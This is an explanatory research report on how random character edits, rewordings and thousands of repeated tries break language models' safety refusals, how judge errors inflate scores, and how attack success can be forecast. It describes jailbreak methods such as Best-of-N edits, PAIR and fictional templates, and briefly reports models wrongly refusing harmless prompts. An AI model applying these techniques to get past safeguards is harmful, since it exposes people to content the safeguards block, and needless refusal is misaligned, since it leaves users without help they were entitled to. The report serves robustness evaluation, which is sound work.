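Less is known about language models. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes limiting the Lipschitz constant of transformers as an open research problem. Developers can still penalise the Jacobian with respect to a prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), such penalties usually require less computation than adversarial training and improve robustness to natural variations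 in the input, but can be less effective against targeted attacks. One likely reason is that the Jacobian describes the effect of very small changes to the embeddings, while replacing a token causes a large jump from one embedding to another.

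## How often do random changes break a language model's refusals?

Randomly editing a harmful request sometimes makes a language model comply when it would otherwise refuse. The main measurement comes from *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, in which Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave safety-trained open models 25 randomly edited copies of each request. With the most effective kind of edit, the share of requests the models complied with was about 12 to 22 percentage points higher than when they were asked once without edits. Some of that increase comes from having 25 tries instead of one, and some from judges that mistake harmless replies for compliance.

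### How text differs from pictures

A random perturbation of text is a random edit, such as replacing a randomly chosen 5% of a prompt's characters with other random characters. The noise failure rate depends heavily on the kind of edit, because text has no natural equivalent of straight-line length. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* lists three ways to measure the distance between prompts. Hamming distance counts the positions at which two strings of equal length differ. Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into the other. Semantic distance compares their meanings. These measures can give very different results. Adding a letter at the start of a sentence and removing one from the end changes nearly every position but takes only two edits. Deleting one letter from "friend" gives "fiend", which means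 something very different, while a paraphrase can change almost every letter and keep the meaning.

Text edits are also discrete. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount and stop just past the decision boundary, but can't replace part of a character. However, a tester can sometimes try every small edit. A 200-character prompt has 18,800 versions in which one character is replaced by a different printable one, so finding the worst takes 18,800 runs if the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. With ten replacements, the prompt has about 10³⁶ versions, which is too many to test.

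A few edits can also make a harmful request harmless or unreadable, whereas a photograph of a whale with a little noise still shows a whale. A model that answers the new, harmless request has not failed, so Vega and colleagues had their judge compare each reply with the original request rather than the edited one.

Language models usually draw each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and compliance on the next. A noise test therefore measures the combined effect of the edits and the sampling. The distance to the nearest failure is also no longer meaningful, since the model may comply with the unedited request. Testers can set the temperature to 0, which makes the model choose the most likely token every time. However, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that some models' replies still varied at this setting.

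Several results for image classifiers therefore do not carry over directly to language models. The √d gap between noise and attacks assumes that a perturbation can point in any direction in a continuous space, and the conversion from failure rate to distance assumes Gaussian noise. Neither assumption fits character edits. Both could hold for the embeddings inside a model, but most points in that space match no text that a user could type. An attacker who can rewrite the whole prompt also need not stay close to the original. The rules for estimating a failure rate from counted failures do carry over, including the 3/N upper limit on that rate when N trials produce no failures.

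Local sensitivity has a closer counterpart in text. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* fixes one reply, y, and compares the model's probabilities for each next token after the original prompt x and after a changed prompt x′:

D(x, x′) = (1/T) Σ JS( p(next token | x, y so far), p(next token | x′, y so far) ).

Here T is the number of tokens in the reply, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Computing the score requires no judge or random sampling. The thesis then takes the largest score over all small changes, so its "robustness to small perturbations" is a worst-case measure and requires a search. Averaging over a long reply may also hide an important change. If a changed prompt completely alters the first of 100 tokens, from a refusal to an agreement, but doesn't affect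 the other 99, the score is only 0.01.

### Twenty-five random edits per request

Vega and colleagues tested 17 open models, three of which had extra defences, on 450 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that covers 45 kinds of request. They also ran a smaller test on GPT-4o. They used six kinds of random edit. Three inserted a string of random characters at the start of the prompt, at the end or at a random point. The other three replaced, inserted or deleted single characters scattered through the prompt. The number of characters inserted, replaced or deleted was always 5% of the prompt's length. The researchers made 25 independent edits of each kind to every request and set the temperature to 0.

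A judge model read every reply. Because the judge made mistakes, Vega and colleagues set a minimum number of flagged replies out of 25 for a request to count as broken. For each kind of edit, they chose a minimum of one, two or three, whichever agreed best with human labels.

The table gives the share of requests that counted as broken by this standard. The columns for inserted strings and character edits each average three kinds of edit. The last column gives the gain, in percentage points, from the most effective kind.

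| Model | Unedited prompt | Inserted strings | Character edits | Largest gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 17.8% | 21.0% | 11.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1% | 19.7% | 28.7% | 14.7 |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7% | 23.5% | 36.9% | 21.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | 25.3% | 35.6% | 16.4 |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3% | 51.3% | 59.9% | 20.0 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7% | 56.4% | 65.8% | 21.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3% | 83.0% | 85.7% | 20.9 |
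| Zephyr 7B | 85.6% | 93.9% | 96.2% | 11.1 |

Vicuna, Mistral and Zephyr had no explicit safety training but still refuse some requests. For the five safety-trained models, the largest gains ranged from 11.6 to 21.6 points. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current models fail.

Character edits broke refusals more often than inserted strings for every model, and the difference was greatest for safety-trained models. Vega and colleagues suggest that scattered edits break familiar words into unusual tokens. The model can still interpret the request, but the request no longer resembles the ones it was trained to refuse. A random string at the end leaves the original tokens almost unchanged. Their tests with stronger edits fit this explanation, since raising the strength from 5% to 10% generally increased the effect of character edits but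 made little difference for inserted strings.

On Llama 2 7B, each try took 0.14 seconds on average, so 25 tries on all 450 requests would take about 26 minutes. For ranking these eight models, however, the test added almost no information beyond sending each request once, unedited. The ranking under character edits is the same as for unedited prompts, except that Phi 3 Small and Llama 3 swap places.

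Random edits were more informative for comparing versions of one model. Developers often quantise a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Quantising Llama 3 to 4 bits raised its compliance with unedited requests by only 1 percentage point, but raised its compliance under character edits from 36% to 50%. Testing only unedited prompts would have missed most of the damage. At 4 bits, Phi 3 Small, Mistral, Vicuna and Llama 3.1 also became less safe under random edits, while Llama 2 and Zephyr hardly changed. Qwen 2 seemed to become safer, but its replies also became worse in general. Quantising to 8 bits changed each model's average result by at most about 2 points.

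Larger models tended to be safer than smaller ones from the same family, but not consistently. Averaged over all six kinds of edit, Vicuna 13B's rate was 9 points lower than Vicuna 7B's. But the rate for Phi 3 Medium, the largest of the three Phi models, was 10 points higher than the smallest model's, and Qwen 2 1.5B was safer than Qwen 2 7B.

Most of the tests left the system prompt empty. Adding one that told the model to be safe also reduced Llama 3's compliance with unedited requests from 24% to 9%. Even with this prompt, randomly deleting characters raised compliance to 20%.

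GPT-4o complied with 35% of the unedited requests, and deletion raised this to 44%. SORRY-Bench includes requests for medical, legal and financial advice, which some developers allow, so the 35% does not necessarily mean that GPT-4o's safety training was weak.

### Edits or extra tries?

At temperature 0, the unedited prompt gets one reply and the edited versions get 25, so the comparison mixes the effect of the edits with the effect of trying more often. At higher temperatures, Vega and colleagues also drew 25 replies to the unedited prompt. The next table gives their results for the safety-trained models at temperature 1, with the single reply at temperature 0 for reference. The fourth column uses the thresholds chosen to match human labels. The last column counts a request as broken if any reply is flagged, the same rule used for unedited prompts.

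| Model | Unedited, one reply | Unedited, 25 replies | Character edits, matched threshold | Character edits, any flagged reply |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1% | 26.0% | 30.4% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | 44.9% | 44.6% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 34.0% | 20.6% | 27.7% |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7% | 40.0% | 43.8% | 60.0% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7% | 77.3% | 73.8% | 81.5% |

Asking the same unedited question 25 times raised the rate by 11 to 31 points. For every model except Llama 2, this increase was larger than the average increase from character edits at temperature 0.

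Whether the edits add anything beyond the extra tries depends on how the evaluator counts. The matched thresholds are stricter for edited prompts, requiring two or three flagged replies instead of one. Under the any-reply rule, one flagged reply is enough for either kind of prompt, but more of the judge's mistakes about edited prompts get through. The real effect probably lies between the figures in the two columns. Deletion, the strongest edit, still added 4 to 7 points for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3 Small under the matched thresholds. For Llama 3.1, character edits lowered the rate on average under both counts.

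A test of a language model's sensitivity to random edits needs a control in which the evaluator runs the unedited prompt the same number of times. Without one, a model whose replies to the same prompt vary a lot will look sensitive to edits.

### Rewordings of refused requests

Rewording a request tests how a model handles its meaning more directly than scrambling its letters does. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on requests for ransomware text, keyloggers and other malware. He kept only the requests that the model first refused, 66 for GPT-4.1 and 65 for GPT-4o, and reworded each one 25 times. The rewordings gave the model a role, changed the amount of detail, added limits, made the request hypothetical or made it more abstract. Heverin then sorted the replies by hand into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance.

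GPT-4.1 refused 94.7% of the reworded prompts and GPT-4o refused 95.6%. But GPT-4.1 at least partially complied with one or more versions of 21 of the 66 original requests (32%), and GPT-4o did so for 18 of 65 (28%). With so few requests, the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

The failures were concentrated in a minority of requests. GPT-4.1 failed on an average of 5.3% of rewordings. If every request had the same 5.3% chance of failing on each rewording, about 74% of requests would have failed at least once in 25 tries. Only 32% did, and those failed about four times each on average, or on roughly one rewording in six.

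Failure rates depended more on what was requested than on the style of rewording. GPT-4.1 failed to refuse 24% of the reworded requests for ransomware text, 9% of those for keylogger code and none of those for malware code. For GPT-4o, the rates were 16%, 7% and 0%. A noise test that leaves out the kinds of request a model refuses least reliably could miss most of the failures.

Heverin chose the five rewording styles because attackers commonly use them, so they are not strictly random perturbations. Some of them also soften the request. A model that refuses to write malware but gives a general description when asked for one may be following its rules. The 32% and 28% may therefore overstate how often the models' refusals broke.

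For a rough comparison, random deletion in Vega and colleagues' test of GPT-4o reduced the number of requests the model refused by a net one-seventh. The two studies used different requests and counting methods, so this does not show that rewording is twice as effective.

### Unstable refusals of harmless requests

Small changes in wording can also make a model refuse a harmless prompt. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tested models on about 10,000 harmless prompts that resemble risky ones, made by paraphrasing 2,000 prompts five times each. Mistral 7B wrongly refused 4.65% of them and Qwen 3 8B refused 4.66%.

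The researchers then compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. They scored how differently the model processed the two prompts in each pair, using its token embeddings, its next-token probabilities and its overall uncertainty about the text. They counted a refusal as severely confused if its average score was at least 0.75. Of Mistral's wrong refusals, 41% were severely confused, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

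That hundredfold difference exaggerates the contrast between the two models. The average scores were 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, with standard deviations below 0.04. The cut-off of 0.75 lies just above Mistral's average but far out in Qwen's tail, so a small shift in the scores produces a large change in the rate.

The study gives a reason to look beyond average refusal rates, since two models can refuse equally often but in different patterns. But it covers only harmless prompts, so it measures excessive caution. A model that refuses harmless requests inconsistently may still respond consistently to harmful ones.

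### How judge errors inflate the score

Small judge errors add up quickly when one flagged reply is enough. Suppose a model refuses a request all 25 times, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 22%.

If the model actually complies with 20 out of 100 requests and always refuses the other 80, the judge's errors would raise the any-of-25 score from 20% to about 38%. With only one attempt per request, the score would be about 21%. Much of the apparent effect of 25 random edits could therefore come from the judge's errors.

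Requiring two flagged replies reduces false alarms to 2.6% of refused requests, and requiring three reduces them to 0.2%. But the test then misses requests the model complied with only once or twice.

Real judges do not make independent errors. Vega and colleagues labelled 1,220 sets of 25 replies by hand. When one flagged reply was enough to flag a set, the judge wrongly flagged 2.4% of sets for unedited prompts. For edited prompts, the rate ranged from 5.5% with strings inserted at the start to 19.7% with replaced characters. Independent errors on 0.9% of replies would produce the 19.7% rate, but only about 0.1% of sets would then contain three false flags. The measured figure was 4.9%. The judge evidently made the same mistake repeatedly on some requests, so requiring more flagged replies helped less than it would have if errors were independent.

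The results depended heavily on how many flagged replies were needed to count as a success. For Llama 3 at temperature 0, replacing characters gave a success rate of 49% when one flagged reply was enough and 34% when three were required. Under the stricter rule, replacing characters raised the rate by 10 points over the unedited prompt, which is less than the 15-point difference between the two rules.

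Even the stricter rule somewhat overstates how often random edits break refusals. After deletion, it still counted 10.7% of harmless sets as broken and failed to count 7.8% of harmful ones. If these error rates were the same for every model, correcting for them would still leave a gain from deletion, but would reduce it from 16 points to 12 for Llama 3 and from 12 to 5 for Llama 3.1.

### When judges do little better than chance

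Judges may be much less reliable on the borderline replies that attacks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. A first judge had flagged all of them as harmful, but the human labellers agreed on only 1,437, about 22%.

The researchers then tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Guessing would score 50%, and many of the judges' scores were close to that. One widely used judge was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to unaltered requests and on 58% of the replies from a larger Gemma model. The judges often made the same mistakes, so agreement between them was not a reliable sign of accuracy.

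These figures apply only to difficult cases, because the sample left out every reply that the first judge had labelled safe, including the many plain refusals that almost any judge would label correctly. A judge can be right about nearly all replies and still do no better than chance on the ones another judge has flagged, which are the replies that determine an any-of-25 score.

The inflation was especially large for Best-of-N, an attack that in this study submitted up to 10,000 randomly edited copies of a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterwards. The correction multiplied each success rate by the share of flagged replies that were actually harmful. This is reasonable if the attack stops at the first flagged reply, but it lowers the rate too much if several replies to the same request are flagged. With ten flagged replies,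 each with an independent 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is over 90%.

Garbled replies are a particular problem for noise tests because scrambled prompts and some defences both make them more likely. Anonto and colleagues treated any reply without a refusal phrase as acceptance, so meaningless text would count as an answer. Model-based judges can make similar mistakes. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that judges wrongly label more replies as harmful when the model has circuit breakers, a defence that can turn a harmful reply into gibberish. These errors could make such a model look less safe than it is.

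The choice of judge can also change a comparison between models. Beyer and colleagues ran two common judges on 5.3 million replies. The success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25 percentage points for individual attacks and up to 24 for individual models, even though one comparison included only versions of Mistral 7B.

A judge can correctly count two replies as compliant even though one is more harmful. Vega and colleagues describe a request for an insulting comment about a child's dancing. Llama 3 wrote the insult when the request was randomly edited, but wrote a polite review with some criticism when an attacking model had rewritten the request. The judge counted both as successes. Success rates may therefore understate how harmful the replies to random edits are compared with the replies to rewriting attacks.

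### Variation between runs

Repeating an evaluation can also give the same attack a different score. Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attacks on five models, using two sizes of the safety classifier Llama Guard as judges. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one to count an attack as successful, success rates fell by 12 to 24 points. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so it came from randomness in the judge's verdicts. Changing that temperature moved one attack's score by as much as 54 points.

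Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row removes false alarms but also discards real failures. If a judge correctly flags a harmful reply 90% of the time, ten independent checks will all flag it only 35% of the time. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 makes the score repeatable without this loss, but the verdicts can still be wrong.

Changing an attack's random seed usually changed its success rate by no more than 20 percentage points, but by 50 for Best-of-N with the larger judge. Part of this variation came from using only ten requests, so a single changed result moves the score by 10 points. The order of the attacks stayed the same across seeds, which supports using such tests for ranking, at least when the differences are large.

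Implementation details also affect how often an attack succeeds. Beyer and colleagues ran one gradient-based attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable settings for the prompt format, the permitted characters and the precision of the weights. Its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they removed the system message. A noise test and an attack that use different settings could therefore disagree for reasons unrelated to robustness.

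The number of requests also limits precision. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 58%. With the 450 requests in Vega and colleagues' test, a rate near 25% has a margin of error of about 4 points. A gain of 12 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the changes of 1 or 2 points after 8-bit quantisation could be.

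## Can a few random trials forecast the result of thousands?

They can, within limits. With 100 random tries per request, researchers have predicted the attack success rate after 1,000 tries to within about 2 percentage points on average. To do this, they had to measure how much the chance of a single try succeeding varies between requests, as well as its average.

An attacker who sends randomly edited copies of a request until one works is searching without feedback, because no reply affects the next edit. Each try alone is an ordinary noise test, but the attacker needs only one success. As the number of tries grows, the result therefore depends less on the model's usual behavior and more on its rare failures.

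### From one try to many

Let p be the noise failure rate for one request, which includes the randomness of both the edit and the reply. If the tries are independent, the model refuses all N of them with probability (1 − p)^N. The attack success rate after N tries is therefore

S(N) = the average over requests of 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a model has probability p of complying on each trial, then over N trials it will almost certainly comply at least once when p is far above 1/N, and will probably refuse every time when p is far below that.

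Suppose Model A has a 1% chance of complying with any given request, while Model B always complies with 1% of requests and never with the rest. Model C also complies 1% of the time on average, but its rate varies between requests, though less than Model B's.

| Tries per request | A: every request fails 1% of the time | C: rates vary | B: 1% of requests always fail |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
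| 10 | 9.6% | 8.4% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 36% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 66% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 83% | 1% |

After 1,000 tries, Model A has complied with practically every request and Model B with only 1% of them. A noise test that sends each request once cannot distinguish the two models, however many requests it includes. Sending each request twice helps, because Model A complies both times with only one request in 10,000, while Model B does so with one in 100.

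Models A and B are the two extremes. For an average failure rate m, S(N) is always between m and 1 − (1 − m)^N. For a given m, an attacker with many tries does best when every request has the same failure rate.

### Why the last requests take so long

Researchers often describe the variation in p with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, many requests have failure rates close to zero. Averaging the N-tries formula over this distribution gives

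S(N) = 1 − Γ(α+β) Γ(β+N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α+β+N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N, this is approximately

S(N) ≈ 1 − C N^(−α),

where C = Γ(α+β)/Γ(β). The share of requests that the model has always refused therefore falls as a power of N. Model C has α = 0.3 and β = 29.7, so ten times as many tries roughly halve that share, from 34% after 1,000 tries to 17% after 10,000.

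This is much slower than the decline for any single request, where each extra try multiplies the chance that all tries are refused by the same factor, 1 − p. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the average falls more slowly because the easy requests succeed first, leaving harder and harder ones. It also proves that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if the density of p also follows one near zero.

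Their analysis of jailbreak data for 159 harmful requests fits this account. Most models had enough very hard requests to produce a power law. Llama 3 8B did not, since every request succeeded within the budget, and its attack success rate rose faster than a power law predicts.

### Ten thousand random edits

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) collected those jailbreak data for *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* by sending up to 10,000 randomly edited copies of each request. They used the same 159 requests, from the HarmBench benchmark, and checked by hand every reply the judge had flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once without edits. Random edits raised this to 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000. For GPT-4o, the corresponding rates were 50% and 89%.

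Both the edits and the extra tries mattered. On three of the models, 500 edited copies succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as 500 unedited ones. These models, too, date from 2024 or earlier, but how their success rates grew still informs forecasting methods.

Hughes and colleagues found that −log S(N) fell roughly as a power of N. They fitted that curve to the first 1,000 tries and predicted the result after 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates.

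*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes statistical problems with fitting a line to such a curve. The points on the curve come from the same tries, so they are not independent, and some are much less certain than others. A power law may also appear only at large N, beyond the range of the fit. When Kazdan and colleagues fitted lines to small samples, some of the forecast success rates were above 100%.

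### Predicting 1,000 tries from 100

The simplest alternative is to estimate p separately for each request and put the estimates into the N-tries formula. This works badly for requests that never succeed in the trials. If a request has p = 0.5%, the model has about a 61% chance of refusing all 100 trials. The evaluator then estimates p as zero and predicts that the request will never succeed, although its chance of succeeding within 1,000 tries is over 99%.

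Fitting one Beta distribution to the counts from all the requests avoids this mistake. The method finds the α and β that make the observed counts most likely, allowing for chance variation in each count. A request with no successes is then evidence of a low failure rate, but not necessarily of a rate of zero. Kazdan and colleagues also made more attempts on the requests with the fewest successes so far. In simulations, this helped most when a few very hard requests were mixed with many easy ones.

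Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used a similar fit in a method called SABER. Its main version starts from the success rate actually measured after n tries and uses only α from the fit:

S(N) ≈ 1 − [1 − S(n)] × (n/N)^α.

For example, if 75% of requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.37, the share still failing after 1,000 tries should be 25% times 0.1^0.37, which is about 0.43. That gives 11%, so the forecast success rate is 89%.

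The test of SABER used the 159 HarmBench requests and 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models and two judges. For each combination, 10,000 replies per request provided the true curve, and SABER forecast the result of 1,000 tries from random samples of 100. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for separate estimates of p.

The table gives the results for random text edits. The average success per try comes from the fitted Beta distributions.

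| Judge | Model | Average success per try | Forecast from separate estimates | SABER forecast | Actual rate after 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench classifier | GPT-4.1-mini | 15% | 77.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| HarmBench classifier | Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 81.1% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 13% | 67.0% | 82.5% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 65.4% | 88.9% | 88.0% |

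According to the HarmBench classifier, Llama was almost three times as resistant as GPT-4.1-mini on a single try, but it complied with more requests after 1,000 tries. The fitted curves cross at about 50 tries. GPT-4.1-mini's failure rates varied more across requests, so many requests were easy to jailbreak, but more were very hard than with Llama. An evaluator who ranked the two models by average failure rate under noise would choose Llama, which is weaker against a persistent attacker.

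With the other judge, the two models' final results were almost equal, but SABER wrongly predicted a clear gap. Its predictions are accurate enough to show that both models are highly vulnerable, but not always accurate enough to rank them.

The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random edits started behind a model trained to write jailbreak text, but had overtaken it by 15 tries.

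The Beta distribution passed statistical tests of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. An evaluator with a fixed number of tries can do better by testing more requests than by repeating each one many times. In a simulation with 10,000 tries, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten tries on each of 1,000 requests.

### A growth rate that keeps changing

A power law has a fixed exponent, but Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, found that the exponent rises as tries accumulate. His explanation borrows from the physics of particles escaping from traps. Each request has a baseline barrier a that protects against a harmful reply, and each random change to the request adds another barrier h. The probability of a harmful reply at temperature T is

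p = e^(−a − h/T),

capped at 1. The barrier h varies randomly from one change to the next, and its typical height depends on the request. Five numbers describe a model: the average and spread of the baseline barriers, the average and spread of a measure of how easily random changes get past the second barrier, and the correlation between the two.

In this model, failure rates averaged over random changes approximately follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Extremely low failure rates are rarer than under a Beta distribution, so the number of requests that have not yet succeeded falls faster than a power law predicts. Forecasts based on a fixed exponent are therefore eventually too low. This may explain why Hughes and colleagues underestimated the highest success rates, and why most of SABER's remaining errors were also underestimates.

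Biroli tested the idea on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The main experiments added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of 400 harmful requests, which a user could not do by typing. For two Qwen models, he fitted the five numbers to 100 random changes per request, with 300 replies to each, and compared the forecasts with a separate run of 10,000 changes. Beyond 100 changes, the predicted share of requests without a success was typically off by a factor of 1.2. For the Beta fit, the factor was 1.6 on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger one.

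On the larger Qwen model, the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 tries to 0.89 at 3,000. Doubling the number of tries would reduce the remaining share of requests by about 20% at the lower exponent and 46% at the higher one. The choice of forecasting method matters less for short forecasts. On the smaller Qwen model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 tries.

With a limited set of requests, the curve changes again once only the hardest request is left. The remaining share then falls exponentially, as it does for any single request. Biroli found that this change came later with larger sets, so it reflected the size of the test rather than a new kind of weakness in the model.

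### The worst of many prompts

A developer may want to know how bad the worst of the many prompts sent to a deployed model will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast this using extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They estimated the probability that each test prompt would produce a particular harmful output, then used the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest in a much larger set of prompts.

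Let Q(n) be the probability of a harmful response that only one prompt in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n, −log Q(n) falls as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. On a base-10 scale, −log Q has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. Applying that factor again gives 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000, which is a probability of about 0.2%. The next step gives about 1.7% for one prompt in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts can therefore indicate a serious weakness even if none of those prompts is likely to cause harm.

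They tried the method on Claude models, using prompts another model had written to ask for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution was too low 72% of the time.

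These tests mostly measured the probability of one fixed text, which takes one model run to compute. A real jailbreak can succeed with many different replies, so measuring its probability usually requires repeated sampling. In a smaller test of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed on more than half of tries.

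*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines more efficient estimates for each prompt with the same branch of statistics. It calculates the chance that at least one of n future prompts will exceed a chosen level of risk. If a share q of prompts exceeds that level, the chance is 1 − (1 − q)^n, which is the N-tries formula with prompts in place of tries. If q is one in 10,000, a deployment that receives 10,000 prompts has a 63% chance of receiving at least one such prompt.

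### Probabilities too small to count

The sampling limit on noise tests applies here too. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that n random samples are almost useless for telling apart probabilities far below 1/n.

One way around this is to estimate the probability of a rare event in stages, as Webb and colleagues did for image classifiers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies this method to language models, defining the stages by a score for how close the model is to producing a chosen token. If there were nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of being reached from the one before, the event's probability would be one in a billion.

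The method is designed to estimate probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It includes a scoring rule for comparing estimates across this wide range, because an underestimate can hide a real danger and an overestimate wastes testing effort. But the method estimates the probability of a single token, and whether a reply counts as a jailbreak usually depends on many tokens and a judge's decision.

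### When forecasts go wrong

Forecasts are least reliable for requests whose chance of success per try, p, is near zero. Suppose 20% of requests have no successes in 100 tries. If the model would never comply with them, the overall success rate will stay at 80% however many more tries are made. If each instead succeeds once in 10,000 tries on average, about 63% of them will succeed within 10,000 tries, and the overall rate will reach 93%. The first 100 tries would look almost the same in both cases, because a request that succeeds once in 10,000 tries has a 99% chance of showing no success in 100.

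A Beta distribution implies that every request will eventually succeed. Feng and colleagues describe an extension with a separate share of unbreakable requests, but an evaluator would still have to estimate that share from requests that have not succeeded yet.

Judge errors distort the results most on these same hard requests. In a blind check of 500 replies from the smaller Qwen model, Biroli found that only 14% of the replies flagged by his main judge were harmful, after adjusting for how he had chosen the sample. On the 20 hardest requests, the judge wrongly flagged about 1.4% of replies. At that rate, the judge is almost certain to count at least one success in 1,000 tries of a request that the model always refuses.

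With this judge, all 400 requests appeared to succeed within 10,000 tries. When Biroli required a second, stricter judge to agree, 39 requests never succeeded. His method still predicted the curve well under both rules, so a method can predict a judge's verdicts accurately and still predict real harm poorly.

A forecast made for one kind of change also fails to carry over to others. On the smaller Qwen model, doubling the strength of the embedding noise raised the median success rate per try from 0.1% to 4.5%, and switching from embedding noise to character edits changed the fitted numbers. In Feng and colleagues' tests of GPT-4.1-mini with the HarmBench classifier, α ranged from 0.16 to 0.99 depending on the attack. Ten times as many tries would reduce the share of requests not yet jailbroken by about 31% at the lowest value and 90% at the highest. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found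 in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that adding adversarial text to a prompt could change the curve from slow polynomial growth to exponential growth.

All these forecasts assume that each try is independent of the replies to earlier ones. An attacker who improves the next prompt based on a refusal changes p during the search, so the N-tries formula no longer applies.

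## Do language models that resist noise also resist optimised attacks?

Formulas that assume independent tries cannot forecast the result of an attack that learns from the model's replies. Among open models without special defences, a noise test still roughly predicts which ones such an attack will break most easily, but sending each harmful request once, unedited, ranks them just as well. Some defences also affect noise-test results and the attack's success to very different degrees.

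A brief literature search found no study that correlates failure rates under noise with the success of optimised attacks across language models. The closest evidence is a small comparison by Vega and colleagues, together with a benchmark of attacks on some of the same models.

### Random edits and two other attacks

Vega and colleagues compared random edits with two attacks, PAIR and DeepInception, on eight open models. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the harmful request and uses the target's replies to improve its next attempt. The researchers allowed it 27 attempts per request. DeepInception places the request in a fictional template and does not adapt to replies. The researchers chose the template's settings at random 25 times. They counted a request as broken if the judge flagged any reply.

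| Model | Plain request | Most effective random edit | DeepInception | PAIR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 33% | 22% | 97% |
| Llama 2 7B | 15% | 40% | 81% | 99% |
| Phi 3 Small | 17% | 56% | 95% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24% | 49% | 48% | 99% |
| Vicuna 7B | 41% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 47% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | 86% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

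PAIR jailbroke every model on at least 97% of requests, so there was almost no difference between models for a noise test to predict. The noise results also understate the risk, because random edits worked on a third of requests to Llama 3.1, while PAIR worked on nearly all.

Using random edits instead of PAIR would save little time. On Llama 2 7B, an attempt took 0.59 seconds with PAIR and 0.14 seconds with random edits, so a full test of one request takes about 16 seconds with PAIR and 3.5 seconds with random edits.

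DeepInception's results vary more. Their Spearman correlation, calculated for this report, is 0.91 with random edits and 0.86 with plain requests, but four of the eight models tie at 100%. The ratio between DeepInception's success rate and that of random edits also differs by model. DeepInception succeeded on twice as many requests on Llama 2, about as many on Llama 3 and fewer on Llama 3.1.

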